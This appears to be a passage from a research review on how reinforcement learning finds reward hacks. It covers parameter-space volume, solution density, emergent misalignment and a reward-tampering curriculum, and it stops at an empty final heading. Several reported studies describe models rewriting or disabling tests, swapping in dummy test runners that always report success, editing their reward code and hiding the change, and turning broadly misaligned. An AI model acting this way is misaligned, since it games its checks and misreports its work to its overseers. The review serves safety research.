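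Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis under that name in 2022. They tested it with Guess and Check, a procedure that redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the networks found this way generalised about as well as trained ones on very simple tasks.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The chance of ending at weights w would then be proportional to ρ(w) exp(−L(w)), where ρ is the distribution of the initial weights and L is the loss. For regions with the same loss, the chance of ending in each would be proportional to its volume under ρ. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave this way if the noise in its gradients were the same everywhere and equally strong in every direction. In practice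 the noise is stronger in steeper directions, and Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks.

They find weaker forms more plausible. In one, training may distort the probabilities within a basin as long as it treats different basins fairly. Another compares two regions A and B that both have low loss:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)].

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and V is the region's volume under the distribution of initial weights. D is the average factor by which training changes the probability of the networks in the region. In the strong form, the last term is zero when the losses are equal. In the weaker form, it only has to be smaller than the volume term. If A has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of B, training will end in A more often unless D is more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large for B as for A.

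### Evidence that gradient descent finds rare networks

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from Peleg and Hein (2024), who repeated the guessing experiments in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They noticed that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights. These made the networks so confident that the loss became tiny as soon as they classified every training example correctly, and training almost stopped.

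Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 small networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing weights, all to tell handwritten 0s from 7s after seeing 16 images. With large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD averaged 96.3%, but guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these networks doesn't change which digit they choose. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the training images perfectly, and the further training improved accuracy on new images in almost every case. The networks that generalised best therefore filled only a small part of the zero-error region, and SGD reached them consistently.

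Guess and Check works only for very small datasets. A random rule labels 32 images correctly with a probability of 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible weight settings and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. The higher the estimate for a combination, the less likely the walk is to move there. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show how much of the space each one fills.

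Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical version of their basic network that fit the training images perfectly scored 28.5% on new images, while the version trained by gradient descent scored 58.7%. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. Across three architectures and two datasets, networks trained by gradient descent scored 21 to 30 points higher with 30 images and 5 to 14 points higher with 600.

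Pakman and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. They cite Yang and colleagues, who used more training data and found that the typical low-loss network often generalised at least as well as a carefully trained one. On this account, the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and volume matters more as the data rule out more functions. The network's design matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves for a simple class of models that Guess and Check generalises worse as the models get wider and better as they get deeper. Peleg and Hein had found that width did no such harm and that depth made guessing worse.

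### Estimating the volume around one network

Guessing weights at random has practically no chance of producing a working language model, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network, which they call the anchor. They then estimate how much of the parameter space around it contains networks that behave almost identically.

They measure differences in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over a set of inputs. If the anchor gives outcome i the probability p(i) and an altered network gives it q(i), the divergence is

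Σ p(i) ln [p(i)/q(i)].

The KL divergence between the outputs of the trained network (the anchor) and an altered copy is zero when the two agree exactly. Scherlis and Belrose usually set the limit at 0.01. For a question with two possible answers, the altered network reaches this limit if it gives 57% to an answer that the anchor gives 50%.

The program then picks many random directions in parameter space and searches along each for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. In two dimensions, the area of the region is π times the average of r². With n weights, the region's volume is the average of rⁿ times the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. To get a probability instead of a geometric volume, the program adds up the density of the initial distribution along each direction.

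The exponent n makes the average extremely hard to estimate. Suppose a network has a million weights and its region is an ellipsoid with half-axes of length 1 in half the dimensions and 100 in the other half. This ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction has a component along every axis, including the short ones, so it leaves the region at a distance of about 1.41. An estimate from ordinary random directions would be too small by a factor of (10/1.41)^1,000,000, or about 850,000 orders of magnitude. The formula is correct on average only because extremely rare directions reach much further, and a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly miss them.

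Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by preconditioning. They stretch the random directions towards changes that affect the network less, then adjust the volume formula to account for the uneven sampling. If the stretch matched the ellipsoid exactly, every direction would give the right volume. For large networks, they base the stretch on the average squared gradient of each weight, which the Adam optimiser records.

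The method has at most a one in 10ᵐ chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude, so when two versions of it give very different estimates for a network, the larger one is almost certainly more accurate. Preconditioning raised the estimates considerably, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how far below the true volumes the estimates still are.

### Poisoned image classifiers

The volume hypothesis predicts that a network that fits its training data but generalises badly has a smaller volume than one that generalises well. Scherlis and Belrose tested this with two image classifiers of 3.4 million weights, trained on small photographs in ten classes. They trained one with an extra loss term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate "poison" set. This network still fit its ordinary training images but did worse on new ones.

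By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, with or without preconditioning. The difference also appeared when Scherlis and Belrose used only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. The researchers hope such estimates will eventually help detect unwanted hidden behaviour, but they have not tested this.

For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and on the poison set also diverged strongly from each other. Volume tends to shrink as a network learns, and the poison term had slowed the network's learning. A comparison between an exploiting model and an honest one could mislead in the same way if one had learned more than the other.

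### Why a tiny volume does not put a network out of reach

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of producing the trained Pythia 31M network by guessing parameters at random is one in 10^(3.6×10⁸). Ordinary training still produced it, so the absolute volume a behaviour fills cannot determine whether training will reach it.

The volume hypothesis depends on the ratio between two volumes, which is hard to measure at this scale. If one region were the size of Pythia's and another were 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller, their probabilities would be one in 10^360,000,000 and one in 10^360,000,100. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, training would practically never end up in the smaller region. But the estimator could not detect the difference, because its samples for a single network already vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

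### Solution density near pretrained weights

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from one trained network, so the networks close to that starting point matter more than the whole of parameter space. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measure how many of them do better than the original. If s(w) is the model's score on a task at weights w, the solution density for a margin m is

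δ(m) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m],

where ε adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight. In their density measurements, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.005. If 30 of 1,000 altered copies score at least five percentage points higher than the original, δ(0.05) is about 3%.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the density rose steadily for several margins as model size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Gan and Isola compare the good solutions near a small model to needles in a haystack and those near a large one to a thicket. The neighbourhoods also differ in size, since the same noise per weight moves a larger model further, typically about 110 for the smallest model and 890 for the largest.

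Improved versions of a large trained model are common enough near its weights that guessing works as a training method. Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 copies of a model with random changes to the weights, kept the best 50 or so, and chose each answer by a vote among them. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, although voting improved those methods too. Guessing achieved almost nothing with untrained networks of any size, and it failed to improve GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights).

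When the researchers tested 500 of the altered copies on seven tasks, those that gained most on one task often did worse on others. An experiment with a small network that predicted the continuation of curves suggests why. When the network had been trained on several kinds of curve, random changes to its weights produced many kinds of continuation. When it had been trained only on straight lines, the changes produced little variety, and when it had not been trained at all, they had almost no effect. Training on varied data seems to leave many different behaviours within a short distance of the trained weights.

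Solution density can be high even if the altered models are no better at the task itself. Gan and Isola broke down the gains of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. Of these gains, 12.3 percentage points came from problems that the original model had got wrong, and 19.0 came from problems that it had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected. Correcting the format isn't cheating, but δ(m) counts any change that raises the score. If the checker had a loophole, copies that exploited it would also count as solutions.

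### The width of behavioural regions

If altered copies of a model show a behaviour by chance, they should show it more often when the behaviour tolerates a wider range of changes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, but they measured this range in activations, the numbers each layer computes for an input, instead of in weights.

Researchers left a model's weights unchanged and trained one vector for each layer, which they added to that layer's activations for every input. This small change raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices, reached 74.5%.

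For nine further behaviours, such as answering in French, writing in bullet points or applying a letter cipher, Gröger and colleagues measured how much they could alter the trained vectors before the behaviour faded. The vectors kept at least half of their effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times their trained length, or when rotated by up to 50 degrees towards a random direction. Rotating them towards another behaviour's vectors weakened the effect more. For four of the behaviours, this halved the effect at about 26 degrees, compared with 44 degrees for a random direction.

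In a space of 1,000 dimensions, only about 10⁻¹¹⁷ of all directions lie within 50 degrees of a given one. Random changes to the weights would almost never find a region of that width if they pushed the activations evenly in all directions, but they apparently push more in some directions than in others. On school mathematics, the successful altered copies had a median cosine similarity of 0.23 to the change that training produced, whereas two unrelated directions in 1,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

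Gröger and colleagues then ran a version of Gan and Isola's random search on all 162 model-behaviour pairs. At each of several noise levels, they made 300 altered copies of the model, kept the 20 best and retested them on new questions. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and scored at least 0.10 higher than the original. The search found experts for none of the pairs in the quarter with the narrowest regions, 3% and 10% in the next two quarters, and 17% in the widest.

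This is some evidence that width makes a behaviour easier to find by chance, but it rests on only 12 pairs with an expert. The strength of the trained vectors' effects may also explain part of the pattern. French, the pirate persona and the grumpy critic had the narrowest regions and no experts in any model, and the trained vectors also had the weakest effects on them. For the grumpy critic, the average gain was 0.19, so an altered copy with half that gain would just miss the threshold of 0.10.

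The width of a region depends on the model's earlier training. Gröger and colleagues mapped the regions of ten behaviours on two-dimensional slices of OLMo-2-7B's parameter space. On average, the regions covered 13% of the slice at an early checkpoint, 40% in the released base model and 78% after supervised fine-tuning.

Training the weights could also produce behaviours at an earlier checkpoint than a constant vector could. At a very early checkpoint of the same model, LoRA taught it to answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while trained vectors worked for only seven or eight. Later in training, the two methods did almost equally well. So training could reach the behaviour by changing the weights even when there was no easily found region for it in activation space.

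### Inferences about exploits

None of these experiments measured the volume or density of a reward-hacking solution. Scherlis and Belrose studied classifiers and language models, Gan and Isola studied benchmark scores, and Gröger and colleagues studied languages, personas, formats and simple rules. Any conclusion about exploits is therefore an inference from these other cases.

Pakman and colleagues argue that large volume comes from simplicity, and that a network counts as generalising well only relative to some outside standard. Exploiting networks therefore might not have small volumes like the poisoned classifiers, even though both do well in training and fail at what their designers wanted. A model that always rewrites the test follows a simple rule that also earns full proxy reward on new problems, so it generalises perfectly by the standard of the proxy. A model that memorises the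 expected answer to each training problem is more like the poisoned classifier, because it has to store something new for every problem. If volume follows simplicity, test-rewriting could fill more space than honest programming, and memorised answers could fill less.

Volume can't fully explain which behaviour a training run produces. In Countdown-Code, whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat depended on whether its fine-tuning data contained cheating examples, even though the honest and cheating regions had the same volumes in both runs. The volume hypothesis compares regions across the whole distribution of initial weights, but fine-tuning had already moved the model to a particular place in parameter space.

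Solution density is a better guide here because it describes the parameter space around the actual starting point. If one in 1,000 random changes to a model produced an exploit, a search with 5,000 guesses would find about five examples, and many other training methods could probably find it too. Finding no exploit in 1,000 altered copies would be only weak evidence of safety, because the density could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Even if the exploit were far too rare to find by guessing, gradient training could still reach it if partial versions earned reward.

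Exploits may become denser as models grow. The training data of large language models include many programs in which someone disabled or weakened the tests, and the curve experiment suggests that varied training data leave many behaviours close to the trained weights. But honest solutions also become denser, so the balance between the two could stay the same or shift towards honesty. Gan and Isola's results don't show which happens, because a single benchmark score does not distinguish changes that improve the model's work from changes that exploit the scoring.

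## Whether a general habit of gaming is easier to learn than a single trick

A trick such as rewriting one particular test earns reward only in environments that use that test, whereas a model that has learned to do whatever scores well can earn extra reward in every flawed environment. Training might therefore tend to produce a model that games its measures in general, even if each single exploit is hard to reach.

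Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) makes an early version of this argument. Cotra imagines a capable model that a company trains on many kinds of task, largely with rewards from human judges. When the judges are wrong about something, the model gets more reward for telling them what they believe than for telling the truth. A model that is "playing the training game" makes its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly disregards the judges' intentions when these conflict with reward. In every such case, it gets more reward than an honest model would. If the company corrects some of the judges' mistakes, such cases become rarer, but an honest model can at best match the gaming model's reward.

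This argument is mainly about which behaviour earns the most reward. In a footnote, Cotra treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, and says she believes it would. Some people had suggested to her that honesty might be an especially simple strategy for a network to learn, but she considers it dangerous to rely on this when gaming consistently earns more.

The general habit might also be easier to reach in parameter space, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose training uses 100 environments equally often, each with its own loophole. Training can reinforce a trick for one environment in at most 1% of rollouts, but it can reinforce the general habit in all of them. If each trick requires a weight change of length 1, and these changes are at right angles to one another, learning all 100 requires a change of length √100 = 10. A general habit that required a change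 of length 3 would be much closer to the starting weights.

However, the general habit leads to high reward only if the model can work out each loophole. If there is only one loophole, memorising a trick that always works is more effective than rediscovering it every time. The argument is therefore strongest for capable models trained in many different flawed environments.

### Narrow and general solutions to the same task

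The closest thing to a direct test comes from models trained to give harmful advice. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. They found that the models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigated why fine-tuned models don't learn only the task in their training data. They had GPT-4o write harmless questions on subjects such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the wrong answers, and every model became generally misaligned. A model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned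 answers to about 40% of general ones. Some answers included claims that women must support men as leaders, or that AIs are superior to people.

Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine was difficult. When the researchers mixed in five examples of good advice on other subjects for each bad medical example, the model still became generally misaligned. With 12, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

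They succeeded by changing the training objective to

L + λD,

where L is the loss on the bad medical answers, D is the KL divergence from the original model on questions about other subjects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This KL regularisation discourages any change in behaviour outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When λ was too small, a model could look narrow but become generally misaligned once the researchers scaled up its weight changes. It had learned the general solution in a weakened form.

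### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the activations of one middle layer, a small LoRA adapter in the same layer, and a larger LoRA adapter there.

The researchers defined a solution's efficiency as how low a loss it achieves for a given size of parameter change. They measured this by scaling each learned change up and down and recording the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change than the general ones to reach their lowest loss. Even when each solution was scaled to its own best size, the general one had the lower loss in all three forms.

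For stability, they replaced part of the learned change x with a random change y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy.

At ε = 0.5, for example, the altered version keeps 87% of x. If y has the same length as x, the noise is proportional to the learned change, which reduces the problem that rescaled weights cause for other measures of sharpness. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three forms.

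The researchers then continued training narrow models without the KL penalty, and the models returned to the general solution. The narrow solutions therefore lay inside the general solution's basin of attraction under the ordinary training objective.

"Narrow" here describes the range of situations in which a behaviour appears, not the size of a region in parameter space. In these experiments, the behaviour that appeared in more situations was also less sensitive to changes in the weights. The researchers measured this sensitivity, or sharpness, but did not estimate either solution's volume.

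Part of the general solution's advantage comes from the method, because a model penalized for changing its other answers can't fit the medical data better than the best model without that penalty. It is more informative that the model returned to the general solution once the penalty was removed, since training could have moved to a narrow solution that fit the data better.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such alternatives by varying the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and searched for runs that were less misaligned than others despite an equal or lower training loss. They found no meaningful difference of this kind. The runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce general misalignment.

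One possible reason for the narrow solution's higher loss is that the model must recognise medical questions before it misbehaves. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer in the data. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives the bad answer a probability of 90% on every medical question. Its loss is 0.11. Suppose a narrow model gives the bad answer 95% on the 97% of questions that it recognises as medical, but only 0.1% on the rest. Its average probability is higher, at 92%, but its average loss is 0.26, because the loss is 6.9 on each question it fails to recognise.

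A weakness of this explanation is that language models recognise medical questions well, so a slightly too broad rule would cover nearly all of them without making a model praise Nazis. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about reward hacking. Every training example contained the bad answer, so the model never had to discover it by sampling. The data did not include a proxy reward distinct from the true reward. The general solution was a tendency to be harmful, whereas a model that games every score could be harmless when nothing is being scored.

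### From one reward hack to others

Taylor and colleagues (2025) came closer to reward hacking in *School of Reward Hacks*, where they fine-tuned models on short conversations in which the assistant exploits a flawed grading rule. *It's Just a Small Weapon* gives the example of a thank-you note whose score depends on how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the habit spread to new tasks, including more realistic ones with more serious hacks. Some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* mentions fantasies about establishing dictatorships. The models learned from demonstrations, so this study too shows how a habit spreads after someone has taught it.

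For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from its own production training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that Anthropic either explained the hacks in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents describing them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. One hack ended the test program early with a code that signals success, and another returned an object that counts as equal to anything.

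According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the models that learned to hack became misaligned on all of Anthropic's evaluations, including those for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. They add that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the hacks without documents or prompts. If so, Claude was very unlikely to sample the hacks until the researchers made them more likely. Anthropic's study is therefore much better evidence about what follows from learning a hack than about how easily training finds one.

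Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most settings. When they used about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of this prompt, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The misalignment was much less consistent than the hacking. The table shows the four Olmo runs with synthetic documents. The average covers six evaluations, and most of it comes from one of them, Frame Colleague.

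| Run | Average misalignment | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

As a control, Golechha and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the result for Olmo 7B was less certain because its control had also become more misaligned. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, training on documents about reward hacking increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. Some of the spread may therefore come from these documents rather than from rewarding the exploits.

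### A general habit or a toolkit

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B without giving them documents or descriptions of the hacks. They used many coding environments and tried to ensure that no single hack would work in all of them. By the general-habit argument, this variety should favour a general habit over a collection of tricks.

Both models learned to hack and did so more often in unfamiliar environments. The increase was large in environments that resembled the training or had an obvious scoring rule, and small in many others. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. In a maze task, a model exploited the file containing the reward function on the few occasions when it looked there. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a mild tendency to use them, not a general drive for reward.

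GPT-OSS also found a single trick that worked across environments the researchers had designed to require different hacks. It replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. A model can therefore score well in many environments without learning a separate trick for each one or a general habit of looking for what each one rewards.

The models showed essentially no misalignment beyond reward hacking, even on the six evaluations from Anthropic's study. But both became generally misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code, so they were not immune. The researchers suggest possible reasons for the difference, including the variety of hacks and the absence of synthetic documents, and acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more general habit.

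*It's Just a Small Weapon* used some of the same environments and also found that hacking spread unevenly. After reinforcement learning, gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding tasks, but only slightly on another set and on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*.

In other experiments, hacking spread between quite different tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that reinforcement learning spread hacking beyond the Countdown-Code puzzles. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to find weaknesses in a reward model. Training it to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both increases are relative to the model before reinforcement learning. A model trained for as long on a sound reward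 would have been a better comparison, since reinforcement learning might increase sycophancy even without an exploit.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as highly generalisable. That seems right when the tasks are similar. The evidence for a habit of gaming every flawed environment is much weaker, because such a habit should have produced more uniform gains in Yudelson and Ivanov's tests.

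Measured rates of misalignment also depend on how researchers train and score the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores for the same answers can change substantially with the judge or the threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on risky financial advice. Training it next on just 40 examples of safe advice cut misalignment sharply, and the model then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the second round made the model misaligned again, which suggests that its earlier resistance was largely an effect of answer length.

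### Characters learned in pretraining

Misalignment may spread through a character the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining data includes many stories about villains and cheats, and a model trained on bad advice may infer that it is playing one. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* argues that this explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that training corrupts the weights. It cites Anthropic's finding that telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is allowed, a method called inoculation prompting, could stop the spread. The model can still learn the hack, but the hack no longer suggests a bad character.

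Golechha and colleagues got less clear results from inoculation prompting. Olmo 7B learned to hack with all six versions of the prompt, and its misalignment on two of the evaluations was highest with the inoculation prompts.

Soligo and colleagues found evidence that models trained on different datasets represent misalignment similarly. In each model, they identified a direction associated with misalignment by comparing the average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from the activations of models trained on other datasets made those models behave well again. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also reports that the general solution affects the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one does.

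Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. Their predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores, so much of the pattern of bad answers seems to exist before the harmful training begins.

This account and one based on geometry could both be true. Pretraining may have built the villain's character so that a small weight change brings it out, which would make the general solution efficient and stable. But the account limits what we can infer about gaming. "Be a villain" may be easy to learn because pretraining data contains so many villains, while a habit of maximising whatever score is in use may have no equally familiar character behind it. The argument for a general habit relies instead on the variety of flawed rewards, which should favour gaming even without such a character.

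### Habits confined to certain conditions

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models can easily learn habits that appear only in certain contexts when the training data contrast those contexts with others. This suggests that a model could learn to game in some contexts without gaming in all of them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

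They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% with that mixture and 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, so diluting the bad data had mostly hidden the misalignment instead of removing it.

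These models had learned something between a single trick and a general habit. Their misbehaviour went well beyond poisonous recipes or insecure code, but it appeared only in contexts that resembled the bad training data. Soligo and colleagues' models, by contrast, became generally misaligned when trained on mixed data. The two groups used different models and datasets, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

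Reinforcement learning in a mixture of flawed and well-designed environments provides a similar contrast, because gaming increases reward only in the flawed ones. A model with the habit Cotra describes would game any new environment where it detected that doing so would increase its reward, whereas a model with a conditional habit would game only environments that resembled the flawed ones. The model's behavior in the maze task looks more like a conditional habit, since an exploit was available and the model seldom looked for it.

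## Whether training reaches the most extreme exploits

Most of the exploits described so far are modest. Flattering the user, padding an answer with lists and hard-coding the output of a visible test all earn slightly more reward than an honest attempt, or the same reward for less work. An extreme exploit may earn a proxy reward far above anything in ordinary training, or tamper with the mechanism that computes the reward.

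Tampering with a reward doesn't always produce an extreme score, and an exploit can get one without tampering. A coding model that rewrites its test tampers with its reward but gets a 1, the same as a model that solves the problem. A string of gibberish that scores twice as high as a good answer leaves the reward model unchanged. If a reward has a ceiling, as test results do, no exploit can score far above honest work, so extreme scores require an open-ended reward.

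### Five steps with and without reward

People who think training misses the most extreme exploits expect these exploits to need many steps in a row, with only the last earning a reward. For example, taking control of a reward mechanism may require finding the right file, working out what it does and getting permission to change it, none of which earns anything by itself. If the starting policy takes each step with probability 1/10, a five-step exploit appears about once in 100,000 rollouts, and a ten-step exploit about once in ten billion.

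If every step earns some reward, training can make each one reliable before the model has to find the next. The model then needs about ten rollouts to find each step, or about 50 for all five, plus the rollouts needed to learn them.

In many environments, only some steps earn reward, and the longest stretch without reward accounts for most of the rollouts needed to find an exploit. If the second and fifth steps earn reward, the model needs about 100 rollouts to find the first two steps and 1,000 to find the other three. The total of 1,100 is about 90 times smaller than the 100,000 needed when only the fifth step earns reward.

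A step toward an exploit is a bigger obstacle if it lowers the reward than if it earns nothing, because training then makes that step rarer. For example, the models that Wu and Tang trained mostly stopped rewriting their tests for a while after their first attempts failed.

The calculation also assumes that the model takes each step by accident. Suppose instead that the model forms a plan to exploit the reward in one rollout out of 1,000, and then completes each of the five steps with probability 0.9. The exploit then appears about once in 1,700 rollouts, even if the intermediate steps earn no reward. If training on easier exploits makes such plans more common, a harder exploit can become likely enough to appear during training before it has ever been rewarded.

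### A ladder from flattery to reward tampering

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first test of such a ladder in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), training language models in a series of environments where the gaming became more serious. At first, a model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later environments rewarded it for praising a user's weak work, and then for altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. In the last environment, which the researchers used only for testing, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward.

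Models trained on the whole series rewrote their reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14%. In seven of those 45, they also altered tests that would have revealed the change. A control model trained to be helpful, but not on the series, never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. At 95% confidence, its true rate was below 0.003%, so training on the easier exploits probably made tampering at least 40 times as likely.

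The models never received a reward for tampering, so the experiment shows that training on small exploits can move a model to a point from which it sometimes samples a much more serious one. If training had included the last environment, a run of 256,000 rollouts would have produced about 350 cases of tampering that training could reinforce. The same run starting from the control model would have produced fewer than eight, and possibly none.

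*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that the tampering persisted after the researchers retrained models not to game and after they added harmlessness training. Since the models were clearly capable of tampering, it attributes the low rate to how rarely gaming generalizes to tampering. But it warns that the curriculum was artificial and may have no natural counterpart. Denison and colleagues chose and ordered the steps, whereas ordinary training environments may have few intermediate steps between flattery and tampering with reward code.

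Later experiments produced much higher rates of tampering by rewarding it directly. All of Wu and Tang's models learned to rewrite their tests without a curriculum, but most of the models in Countdown-Code did not. In both environments, a model could change the test with a single edit, so these results provide little evidence about how often training would find tampering that requires a long sequence of actions.

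### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), proves theorems about extreme scores. It models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as x grows. Stock-market returns behave roughly like this, with crashes far more common than a normal distribution would predict.

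The usual penalty for drift is proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, a policy can exploit it while incurring almost no penalty.

The proof starts with the original model and changes only how often it produces outputs that score above some cut-off t. Let F(t) be their frequency in the original model. The new policy produces them with frequency c/t, where c is a constant, and keeps everything else in proportion. Each of these outputs scores at least t, so together they add about (c/t) × t = c to the average reward, or more. The KL divergence is roughly

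(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / F(t)].

The table shows this quantity for c = 10, which corresponds to a gain of at least about ten points. The heavy-tailed case uses F(t) = t⁻³, and the light-tailed case uses F(t) = e^(−t).

| Cut-off t | Share of outputs above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.15 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

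With a heavy tail, the penalty for gaining ten points shrinks as the cut-off rises. The policy in the last row behaves like the original model in all but one output in 100,000, yet it gains all ten points with almost no penalty. If those rare outputs score highly only because of errors, the true reward is no higher than before training. With a light tail, the penalty for the same gain is always about ten, so it limits how far a policy can exploit rare outputs.

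Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result either. The theorem that guarantees one also assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this assumption seems to be false in practice. They think its failure explains why the true reward fell when earlier researchers optimised hard against reward models, even if those models had light-tailed errors. On this explanation, the features that produce a large error also make a response worse.

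### From an optimum to a training run

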